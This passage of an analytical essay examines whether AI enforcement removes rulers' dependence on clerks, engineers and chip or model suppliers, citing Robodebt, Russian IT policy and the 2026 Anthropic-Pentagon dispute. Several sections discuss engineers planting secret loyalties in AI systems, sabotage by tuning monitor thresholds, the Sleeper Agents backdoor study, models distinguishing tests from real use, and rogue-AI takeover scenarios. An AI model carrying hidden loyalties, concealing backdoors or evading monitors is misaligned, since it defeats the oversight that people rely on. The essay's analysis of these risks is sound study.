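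None of the five people is armed. The government could freeze the account without making the transfer, using only three people. Each additional owner also adds little work. If the analyst spends 15 minutes on each match, 10,000 shareholders take about 310 working days, while evicting 10,000 farming families in the earlier example took 100,000 working days.

Canada's government used both methods in February 2022, when lorry drivers protesting against pandemic rules blocked the centre of Ottawa. Tow-truck companies were reluctant to help, and clearing the streets took a large police operation. Meanwhile, banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million, using names from the police and without court orders. The tow-truck companies' reluctance gave the protesters some protection in the street but didn't protect their bank accounts. The banks released most of the accounts within days,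 and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the government's use of emergency powers had been unreasonable.

Automation can also remove the clerks. From 2016, Australia's welfare agency used a formula that spread people's yearly earnings evenly over the year, and sent debt notices to those who appeared to have been overpaid. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, could send that many notices in a week. The agency wrongly demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected around A$750 million of it. Some staff warned that the debts were wrong, but the agency kept sending notices until people challenged the scheme in court. The formula was simple arithmetic, so this kind of enforcement did not require advanced AI.

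A change in a database can also hide the purpose of an order from the people who carry it out. In 2022 customers of several rural banks in China's Henan province could not withdraw their savings, and some planned to travel to the provincial capital to protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts that local officials reportedly turned the depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them. A city disciplinary body later counted 1,317 depositors with red codes and punished five officials. The guards who enforced the codes at stations and buildings could not tell a protester from someone with an infection, so they had no particular reason to refuse. Depositors still held a large protest in the city that July, and the authorities began repaying the smaller deposits soon afterwards.

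Rulers may be limited by their own need for the financial system. The Journal of Democracy (2026) summarises an argument by the economist Rabah Arezki that rulers can't switch off digital payments without ruining their own economies. This protects the network as a whole much better than it protects any one customer, because a ruler can freeze 280 accounts and leave everyone else's working. If he froze accounts often enough, though, people would move their savings into cash, gold or foreign banks, which are harder for him to reach.

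Enforcement through records still depends on some force. Brokers obey because the state could close their firms and send their directors to prison. But a government needs only enough police to threaten a few hundred firms, far fewer than it would need to visit every owner. Houses and farms are different, because changing the land register doesn't make the occupants leave.

The United Arab Emirates' plan to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations by about 2028 would bring its civilian offices closer to the table's last column. How close depends on what counts as half. If agents carried out 99 of a procedure's 100 steps and an official approved the last, the government could call the procedure almost fully automated, but the official could still refuse. Foreigners make up most of the country's population, and their right to stay depends on residence permits. If an agent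 could cancel a permit without an official's approval, the resident could lose her job and home, and the government would need to send police only if she failed to leave.

### Whether seeing is enough

Lian calls the gap between watching people and coercing them the "last-mile problem". Surveillance may identify a strike's organiser, but somebody still has to arrest her. Lian also expects autocrats' costs to rise in unexpected ways.

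*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how Iran used street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. The cameras also didn't stop people from joining the January 2026 protests, which took place in all 31 provinces. The government stayed in power because armed men were willing to shoot protesters.

China's control of its population also relies on many people. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point to neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations, which were part of everyday life long before the cameras. Recorded protests have kept rising despite the surveillance, with causes that include land seizures and demolished homes. Carrozza and colleagues concede that there might have been more protests without it. Protests over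 land seizures are also a sign that local governments still manage to seize land, with human helpers.

Faster AI progress would do most to automate the remaining human work in enforcement where the property is a record, though little of that work is left. For arrests and evictions, it could let one operator supervise many robots instead of steering one. Faster AI progress alone would not build, charge or repair the robots, and the engineers who did this work could also refuse.

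### False alarms and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that rulers will still have to choose between false alarms and missed threats even with better AI. The choice is harder when monitoring a whole population than an army, because real threats are rarer. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system is 99 percent accurate, it will probably catch all or nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If officials checked every alarm, the system would lose its speed.

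Two other difficulties do not depend on computing power. People who know what a system looks for will use coded language or leave their phones at home, so the system is always learning from behaviour that has already changed. Local officials also supply much of the data, and they have a reason to under-report trouble when Beijing wants stability and to exaggerate it when Beijing wants vigilance.

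Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is true for a given error rate, but error rates can fall. If the system wrongly flagged one in 10,000 innocent people instead of one in 100, it would produce about 100 false alarms per million innocent people instead of 10,000. AI agents could also follow up each alarm by reading the person's messages and bank records, which would ease the bottleneck of human checking. The agents would still repeat mistakes caused by doctored data, and no data can reveal a decision that someone hasn't yet made.

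The dilemma matters less for seizing property than for detecting plots, because a ruler has to guess who his secret enemies are but can look up who owns a block of flats. He would need prediction only to work out which owners might resist. If machines could protect him from angry crowds, he would also have less to fear from the people he wrongly punishes, so he could choose a low threshold and accept the innocent victims.

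### Two million troops

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) examines whether a rogue AI could overpower the American military, which has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. The military's aircraft, ships, tanks and small arms are mostly under physical guard, off the internet and operated by human crews. Steckler once commanded a company with about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones, and says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it even if they had controlled the internet and the power grid. Today's drones also need people to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

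A human faction led by a president wouldn't have to hack a helicopter, because he could order its crew to fly. But the crew would have to obey, so the same facts show how many people an American faction would still depend on. Judging by how slowly the military has changed in the past, the faction could not replace them quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. In his Carnegie paper, Steckler adds that the army took twelve years to replace a fitness test.

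In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them a model that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy, including the division of the aircraft and its munition between two offices. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. A single command may settle some of these disputes, but for now its drones will still need pilots, as other forces' drones do.

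Steckler expects a total war with a country such as China to remove most of the cultural, political and bureaucratic obstacles. Ukraine's robot missions quadrupled in nine months, which supports his view. Faster AI progress would help with some technical obstacles. For example, the best object-detection models that fit on a small device perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions, and that gap could shrink quickly. But software can't immediately provide factories, retrain whole brigades or replace the Chinese parts that drone makers rely on.

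These delays also apply mainly to large militaries with a lot of old equipment. A small state that wanted a few thousand robots to guard a palace and police a capital would not have to win over officers committed to older weapons, but it would still have to wait for robots that work.

### Fighting an army and policing a city

Battlefield results are a poor guide to what machines could do against civilians. Russian soldiers near Lyman had drones to destroy the robots coming towards them. A crowd in a suburb has no drones or jammers, so a robot that is useless at the front might still clear a street. But a faction that wants rent from a city has to leave the buildings standing and most of the residents alive, while an army can treat nearly everything in front of it as a target. Destroying targets also doesn't necessarily bring control, since the United States hit 13,000 targets in Iran without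 gaining control of any streets there.

Controlling a population also takes many people. American counterinsurgency doctrine used to suggest about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 200,000 for a country of 10 million. If robots could do this work, the number that one operator could supervise would matter more to the argument than whether a robot could win a gunfight. The faction would still have to find 200,000 people if each robot needed its own pilot, but only 5,000 if one operator could supervise 40 robots, and it might find that many in a single clan or sect.

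Machines may therefore become good enough to evict farmers well before they can defeat a trained army. In the meantime, a faction would still need human soldiers to fight foreign enemies, and it would have to keep paying for their loyalty because they could overthrow it. But it would no longer have to send them to the farms, so their reluctance to evict their own relatives would no longer protect farmers.

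## Dependence on engineers and on the machines themselves

One operator can supervise 40 robots only while other people keep the robots' software working. Someone has to connect new cameras, correct the face-recognition system when it starts making mistakes, and retrain the models when the regime's opponents change their habits. A faction that dismissed its soldiers would still need these people. Gunitsky and his co-author Bruce Schneier think such workers would have much the same power over the faction as the soldiers did.

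### Digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier call the engineers who run a ruler's AI systems "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Rome's emperors and sometimes chose them. The systems need a small staff to build, maintain and retrain them, and the work is too technical for the ruler to judge. He therefore depends on fewer people than before and understands less of what they do. They also decide which threats the systems report to him and in what form.

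An engineer could abuse this position without doing anything that looked like sabotage. One way is to change the alarm threshold, which *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* treats as a dilemma for rulers. In the earlier example of 10,000 soldiers, the system flagged 45 of the 50 plotters and 199 loyal soldiers. Suppose an engineer who sides with the plotters raises the threshold, so that the system catches only 20 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of loyal soldiers. It now flags about 10 of each. The ruler sees alarms fall from 244 to about 20, and the share that are correct rise from 18 to 50 percent. He may well conclude that the system has improved, although it now misses 40 plotters instead of 5.

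In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries drove most of the way from Rostov to Moscow in a day, and Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a later ruler in the same position who gets his warnings from software. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could hold back alerts for a few hours or make a recognition system fail. They wouldn't have to attack anyone, just as the praetorians helped bring down Nero in AD 68 by abandoning him for a rival.

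Rome also has a less encouraging precedent for engineers. In 193 the praetorians auctioned the throne to a rich senator, Didius Julianus, who kept it for about nine weeks. Septimius Severus then marched on the city with legions from the Danube, dismissed all the guardsmen and replaced them with his own soldiers. The praetorians could sell the throne because no other force in Rome could match them, and engineers likewise have power only while nobody else can do their work.

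### What Russia gave its programmers

Russia provides the main evidence that rulers already feel this dependence. Programmers began leaving after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and by the end of the year the government put the number of them abroad at about 100,000, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce. According to Gunitsky, the Kremlin responded with deferments from conscription, tax exemptions for IT firms and subsidised mortgages. When Putin ordered mobilisation seven months after the invasion, IT workers received full waivers.

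Gunitsky argues that even if a surveillance system needs only a few engineers, a regime has to keep the whole pool, because it can't know in advance which ones it will need and can't train new ones quickly. The regime can therefore end up giving large benefits to an entire industry, including many people who will never hold one of the indispensable jobs.

But the programmers won these benefits by leaving the country, one at a time. The package gave those who stayed no say over what the state built. A draft waiver is also easy to grant for a government that can send people to the front. It ties the worker to his employer, since a programmer who leaves the industry can lose his protection. The government has since reduced some other benefits. In 2024 it stopped offering the cheap mortgages in Moscow and St Petersburg, and since 2025 IT firms have paid a 5 percent profits tax instead of none.

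Stalin also needed engineers, and he imprisoned some of them. The secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and as a prisoner he designed the Tu-2 bomber with other arrested engineers. Tupolev was very hard to replace, but he couldn't leave, and he could have been killed for refusing to work.

### What a walkout would cost the ruler

Hold-up power is the ability to extract concessions by withholding something the other side cannot quickly replace. Engineers' hold-up power depends on how much fails if they stop work and how fast, how long the ruler needs to replace them, and whether enough of them will stop together.

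Suppose that a surveillance system without maintenance loses 60 percent of its usefulness at a steady rate over 100 days and then gets no worse. Suppose also that new engineers restore it as soon as they arrive. The table compares a strike to an act of sabotage that causes the whole 60 percent loss at once.

| What the engineers do | Time to replace them | Ruler's loss, in days of full service |
|---|---|---|
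| Strike | 200 days | 90 |
| Strike | 20 days | 1.2 |
| Sabotage | 20 days | 12 |

If the ruler can replace the strikers ten times as fast, his loss falls by a factor of 75, because hardly anything has broken by the time the new staff arrive. Sabotage does more damage than a strike but is also more dangerous for the engineers. The table leaves out timing, which could matter more than anything in it. A six-hour outage that would mean little in an ordinary week could be fatal to the ruler during a coup.

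Twitter gives a rough idea of how slowly a large system decays. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and within six months had cut its staff from nearly 8,000 to about 1,500. The site failed more often but mostly kept running with far fewer people. However, one engineer could now break a large part of it. In March 2023, links and images stopped working for many users, and the newsletter Platformer reported that a single engineer working on the project had caused the failure by mistake.

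Engineers find it harder to coordinate in a police state than in an ordinary company. If ten people understand a system, the ruler may need only one of them to stay. Those who want to leave have to find out who agrees with them without alerting anyone who doesn't. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* warns about surveillance of officials, which would make this riskier still. Engineers would be easier to watch than most officials because their tools normally record who changed which line of code and when.

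### The Google employees who refused

Google's employees could organise far more freely. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google became one of its contractors. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war". About 4,000 eventually signed, still less than one in twenty of the staff, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

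Nine Google engineers had even more effect for their number. Bloomberg reported that they refused to build a security feature the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and that the company postponed it. They didn't need thousands of signatures, because Google couldn't easily get the feature from the rest of its staff.

The employees changed what Google did, but they didn't stop Maven. Other contractors carried on the work, and Maven grew into the American military's targeting system. Google later became less accommodating. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to work on weapons.

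Rival firms wanted to hire the signatories, newspapers reported their complaints, and nobody could imprison them for resigning. Engineers working for a controlling faction would probably have none of these advantages. On the other hand, a small state with only one team that understands its systems might have no alternative to that team, whereas the Pentagon could turn to other American contractors.

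### When AI does the engineers' work

*Liberty by Design* argues that institutions often avoid illegal acts because employees might refuse to carry them out, or might comply and then tell the public. Once an institution is fully automated, both restraints disappear. If AI could replace the engineers too, they would no longer be able to restrain a ruler in these ways, and the ruler would not need waivers or prison workshops to keep them.

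AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories such as Anthropic and does a growing share of their research. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing the code themselves.

People still supervise the AI systems, choose the laboratories' goals and decide what to release. The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of who has this authority. Even if AI writes every line, an engineer who must approve the update can refuse it or approve a version that suits her.

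Automation would therefore weaken engineers' bargaining power in one way and strengthen it in another. It greatly shortens the time a ruler needs to replace them, which removes nearly all of his loss in the strike example. But it also reduces the number of people who have to agree before they act, so three engineers with full access could be more dangerous than 300 who each control a small part of the system. In the loyalty-pay model, the total bill for 100 operators was higher than for 10,000 soldiers unless the operators' chance of success also fell.

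AI also weakens the premise that a ruler can't judge technical work. He could have another system read every change the engineers make and explain it in plain language. If that system catches 90 percent of hidden sabotage, and a second one works independently and does as well, only one attempt in 100 gets past both. But two copies of the same model would tend to miss the same things, so the figure might stay close to one in ten. The ruler would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the checkers, which he couldn't judge by himself.

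Gunitsky maintains that AI systems won't run themselves in the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that they soon would. AI laboratories increasingly use AI for programming and research, which makes the researcher's view more plausible, at least for software. Engineers may keep their leverage for longer inside ministries, where old databases don't match and only one person may remember how two of them connect. Many rulers will also depend on foreign companies for their best models, and those companies could refuse service even if every engineer at home were loyal.

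Unlike most soldiers, engineers would help build their own replacements. If they expected the faction to dismiss them, they could give a system the kind of secret loyalty Forethought warns about, so that it would obey them in an emergency. If that system later helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, and the engineers could keep some of their power after losing their jobs.

### Whether the machines would be loyal

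Gunitsky begins his essay with a fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about King Murdas, a paranoid robot who kills his ministers and family. Murdas then has himself extended into every corner of his capital, so that nobody is left to betray him. But when he falls asleep, his dreams begin to conspire against him.

Rulers have mainly relied on pay and punishment to keep their soldiers loyal, and the loyalty-pay formula includes only these. Neither motivates a machine. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) similarly argues that law can't hold an autonomous AI system to account, because the system is not a legal person and the threat of sanctions doesn't affect it. He argues that authoritarian states are as exposed to this problem as democracies, just as even the strictest autocracy can't stop polluted air from blowing across its border.

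The comparison with pollution is loose, because a ruler who owns his machines can retrain them or switch them off. It is more convincing if he can't do without them. Veitch expects AI to become harder to withdraw as states build it into their basic functions, and a faction with no soldiers left couldn't switch off its machines for a week to look for faults.

Testing a model's behaviour doesn't always reveal such faults. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and one method taught the models to conceal it better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had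 no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. A ruler's auditors would thus have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden loyalty, but they would have to be skilled and loyal themselves, at least until AI could do the auditing.

Identical machines could also all fail or change sides at once, a risk that human armies mostly avoid. Soldiers have different friends, fears and grievances, so they seldom all defect together, but robots that run the same model share its faults. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that disabled the whole force or turned it against the faction, the chance of at least one such fault in 30 years would be about 26 percent. Using several different models would lower the risk, but the faction would have more systems to check and would need more people who understand them.

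Steckler doubts that rogue AI could seize military power by force. He is responding to people such as the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, who describes how AI agents might take control of an AI company and then of the armies that depend on its systems. At present, a rogue AI would have to get past the human crews of American aircraft, ships and tanks. A faction that replaced its crews with machines would remove that obstacle. Steckler also thinks poorly controlled AI in military settings is already a large threat.

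A ruler could answer that he only has to trust machines more than he trusted people. A sultan couldn't see what a mamluk was thinking. The ruler can't see what a general is thinking either, but he can test a model in thousands of staged coups, which he can't do with a general, and restore an earlier version if an update behaves badly. He can also put different models in charge of the palace and the army, so that neither can take over alone. These are real advantages, but models can often distinguish tests from actual use, so a model that behaves well in a staged coup may not do so in a real one.

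The danger to the ruler also depends on the job the machines do. It is greatest with systems that make their own plans and control weapons, and he may be able to confiscate a great deal of property without them. A program that freezes accounts or reads number plates doesn't need any wider understanding of what it is doing. Australia's Robodebt formula, for example, did a great deal of harm but could never have plotted against the government.

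Even a serious risk from the machines wouldn't recreate the old bargain. A ruler who doubts a general can give him an estate, and the general then has a reason to want courts that will protect it. Rewards won't make robots more reliable, so the ruler spends the money on testing them instead. Faulty robots might fail to evict a farmer, but they could just as easily evict the wrong one. If the ruler's doubts were strong enough, he might keep a few hundred human guards near the off switch, and he would have to pay them enough to keep them from using it against him.

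## Dependence on chip makers, model suppliers and compute owners

A faction with a few hundred loyal guards and engineers would still need chips, batteries and spare parts for its machines, mostly from companies it doesn't own. Earlier rulers also depended on suppliers, but some of theirs were easier to replace. Thousands of farms could produce the beef that contractors sold to the British Navy, whereas only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

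### What an automated force consumes

The table shows who controls most of the supply of each input in 2026, and what would happen to a force that already had its machines if deliveries stopped.

| Input | Who controls the supply | If deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for large AI models | Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones on machines from the Dutch firm ASML | Existing chips work until they fail |
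| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 60 percent of the world's cloud market | Rented capacity can end the same day |
| Electricity | Usually national utilities; three firms make most large gas turbines | Existing plants keep running, but new ones take years |
| Model access | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest models; anyone can download weaker ones | A rented model stops at once |
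| Model updates | The model's developer | The model falls behind newer ones |
| Communications | National telephone companies; SpaceX dominates satellite internet | Links fail within seconds |
| Motors | China makes about 90 percent of the rare-earth magnets they use | Robots run until their motors wear out |
| Batteries | China makes more than three-quarters of lithium-ion cells | Robots lose range as their batteries age |
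| Spare parts | The robot's maker | Broken robots stay broken |

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, has the most concentrated supply. Nobody can set up a new chip maker quickly. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips and could buy ASML's machines. But an automated force needs the scarcest chips for only part of its work. Software that reads a whole country's messages may need thousands of them, while a $300 Ukrainian module can guide a drone to its target.

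Communications are less scarce but can fail much faster. In July 2025 SpaceX's Starlink network went down for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the connection had failed along the entire front. That was an accident, but a deliberate cut would have had the same effect. SpaceX has since merged with the AI company xAI, and The Next Web points out that one company now provides satellite links and also builds AI models for the American military's classified networks. A government in a dispute with that company could lose access to both.

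A machine's maker or dealer may also be able to disable it remotely. In 2022 Russian soldiers took almost $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that when some of the combine harvesters reached Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, the thieves couldn't start them because someone had locked them remotely, though they could still sell the machines for parts. If a faction's robots needed their maker's permission to start, the maker would have the same power over the faction.

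### Loss per month times months to replace

For suppliers, a simple measure of hold-up power multiplies the faction's monthly loss by the time it needs to find a substitute:

hold-up power = loss per month of withdrawal × months needed to replace the input

Suppose a faction uses a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The model does work worth 100 a month to the faction, and the best model the faction could download for free would do work worth 60. The supplier can cut off access at once, in which case the faction falls back on the free model and loses 40 a month.

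If the faction has already copied the model to its own machines, it loses nothing on the first day but stops getting new versions. Suppose the monthly value of its copy falls a further 2 behind that of an up-to-date model each month. After seven months the shortfall is 14 a month, and it has averaged 7 a month.

| Months needed to replace the model | Hosted model: total loss | Copied model: total loss |
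|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 7 | 280 | 49 |
| 12 | 480 | 144 |

The loss from the copied model grows with the square of the delay, so a supplier who can hold out for a year has far more than twelve times the power of one who can hold out for a month. But a faction with its own copy has time to look for another supplier.

Chip makers would be the hardest suppliers to replace, but they would have the least power to stop a force that was already running. Chips that the faction owns, much like a copied model, keep working after the supplier cuts it off. If half a percent of them fail each month, the faction will have lost about 11 percent after two years, which it could have covered by buying spares beforehand.

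The measure needs two corrections. If the faction has a stock of the input or knows that a withdrawal is coming, the time this gives it should be subtracted from the months needed to replace the input. The supplier must also be willing to act. A company may never use its power if it would lose its licence or have its directors imprisoned for doing so.

### Two models that disappeared in an evening

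On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an order from the American government to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could ensure compliance only by disabling both models for every customer. AP published *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) at 10:36 that night.

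The government gave no details of its security concern in the letter. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

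In the example above, a faction would lose about 24 from 18 days without a hosted model. Most customers probably lost less, since Fable had been on general release for less than a week and Anthropic's older models stayed available. But nobody knew on 12 June that the models would be back by the end of the month, so a foreign police force that had built its patrols around one of them would have had to start replacing it that night.

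The case also shows that a supplier may not be the one who decides whether its service continues. Anthropic disagreed with the order but withdrew the models. A faction abroad that rents an American model therefore depends on both the company and the US government, and either can end the service.

### The Pentagon's copy of Claude

Anthropic couldn't switch off the model it supplied to the American military. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the model, Claude, since 2024. In February 2026, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, where it was available through the contractor Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

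In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for departments such as Defense to phase them out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

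Anthropic did not withdraw Claude, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) suggest that it couldn't have done much else. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it can't access, alter or shut down the military's copy, or see what users ask it. The two bans existed only in a contract. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The company could still refuse to supply later models.

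Two courts drew different conclusions from this. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that nothing in the record showed how the company could sabotage a deployed model. She struck down the designation that had been made under one procurement law. Hegseth had made a second designation under a broader law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

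Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but pointed out that the company shapes every new version of Claude through training. The military can't keep using models that "remain trapped in amber". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

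Both courts could be right about the technology. Lin considered a copy that the military already had, which would lose almost nothing in the first month without updates. The appeals judges considered the years afterwards, when the loss from missing updates becomes large.

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon about seven months, though a source close to Palantir had said that swapping one model for another was simple (Scientific American, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). In May the department made agreements with seven companies for its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and a start-up called Reflection (DW). As of 11 September, it expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had missed its original target of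 the end of August because so many systems used Claude (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

The monthly loss might have been modest even if Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off. By Steckler's figures, Maven without Claude could still have processed almost three times as many targets a day as American forces were striking in Iran. Claude also helped with research and intelligence analysis, where the loss is harder to estimate.

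Anthropic had much more at stake. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. But more than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the government's measures, and it told the court it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the agreement's value. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. The punishment therefore reduced the hold-up power of suppliers who had no part in the dispute.

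Even so, the government still wanted some of Anthropic's products. In April 2026, while the dispute was in court, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with unusual abilities in cybersecurity. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it, according to news reports. Officials could treat Claude as replaceable because several companies sold something similar, but Mythos had fewer substitutes.

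### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has withdrawn some services from a military customer. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company investigated, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It continued its other work for the Israeli military.

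According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Israeli officials said Microsoft's decision did no operational damage. The unit had seven weeks' warning and seems to have needed only a few days to move its recordings, so Microsoft had less power over it than a supplier of hosted services ought to have. The unit lost some AI services, and setting up on another cloud would presumably take time and money.

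Microsoft acted because journalists reported what the unit was doing. The company says it doesn't read its customers' data, and Anthropic can't see the military's prompts. A supplier can enforce its terms only if it learns that a customer has broken them, and it would be much less likely to find out if a faction controlled the press and the courts.

### An American data centre in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates wants to host American chips. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building it. American companies will run the data centres. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and its first 200 megawatts are planned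 for 2026.

Washington then held back the chips for several months. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved the first shipments after the Emirates made firm plans to invest in the United States, and that the licences covered American companies' data centres but not G42. In November the department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if it met security conditions. G42 had already removed equipment made by China's Huawei from its systems to reassure the Americans.

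So the government in Abu Dhabi made concessions before the campus had any chips to lose. It would be more dependent once its own offices relied on the campus. If the AI agents that are due to run half of federal government operations used models hosted there, an American operator or an order like the one of 12 June could stop them in an evening. The Emirates have some leverage, because American companies want their cheap energy and investment. But those companies could replace Abu Dhabi with another site more easily than Abu Dhabi could replace Nvidia.

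The United States wanted investment and protection for its technology, and the Emirates could provide both without changing how they treated ordinary homeowners.

### How a state can escape its suppliers

A government can commandeer anything inside its borders, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. The June order shows how quickly a company will comply with a demand it considers wrong. If the controlling faction is the American government, American companies have less power over it than their market shares suggest, because it can punish their directors. Coercion may still serve the faction poorly, because it can force a company to hand over its current model, but the quality of next year's model depends on whether the engineers do their best work.

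Foreign rulers have less to seize. The Emirati police could take over the data center campus in Abu Dhabi in a morning, and the chips would probably keep working if local staff could run them. But the country would get no more chips, and it could not seize any model that ran on computers in Virginia.

Stockpiling works best for a force that isn't fighting a war. Suppose a faction has 10,000 police robots and each needs a new battery every two years. Twenty thousand spares would keep them running for six years and, at $500 each, cost $10 million. Batteries age on the shelf, so the faction couldn't store decades' worth. Ukraine launched about 450,000 small attack drones in June 2026, and even a very large stock would have lasted only weeks. Suppliers would therefore have much more influence over a faction with a dangerous foreign enemy than over one that only had to control its own population.

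Unit 8200 switched suppliers in days and the Pentagon in months. Switching helps only if the new supplier doesn't share the old one's objections or answer to the same government. All seven companies that signed with the Pentagon in May are American, so a foreign ruler who lost one of them because of an export order would probably lose the rest too. He could download an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run, and nobody could take back the copy on his machines. Every improvement in free models reduces the power of the companies that rent out better ones. In the example, the free model is worth 60 a month, and the ruler loses 280 if he goes seven months without the hosted one. If the free model were worth 90, he would lose only 70.

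Some states can build their own automated enforcement systems. China has strong models and its own AI chips from Huawei, and it makes most of the world's magnets and batteries, though its chip makers can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. Few other countries could attempt this. A state with ten million people could assemble drones and train guards, but it would have to buy advanced chips from abroad for the foreseeable future.

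A cut-off therefore mainly endangers a ruler who rents foreign models and owns few of his machines. A faction that controlled Washington or Beijing could prevent most of the danger, and a faction with a modest force and its own copies of everything that force needs could delay the effects for years.

### When the supplier is the faction

These companies could restrain a government, but Ajeya Cotra argues on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the leading AI company could itself become the power that governments depend on.

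She argues first that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need it to find and repair flaws fast enough. Auditors may need it to detect fraud, and police to stop killings by drone. Eventually every army would rely on AI to defend it against the others' AI, and none could safely switch its systems off.

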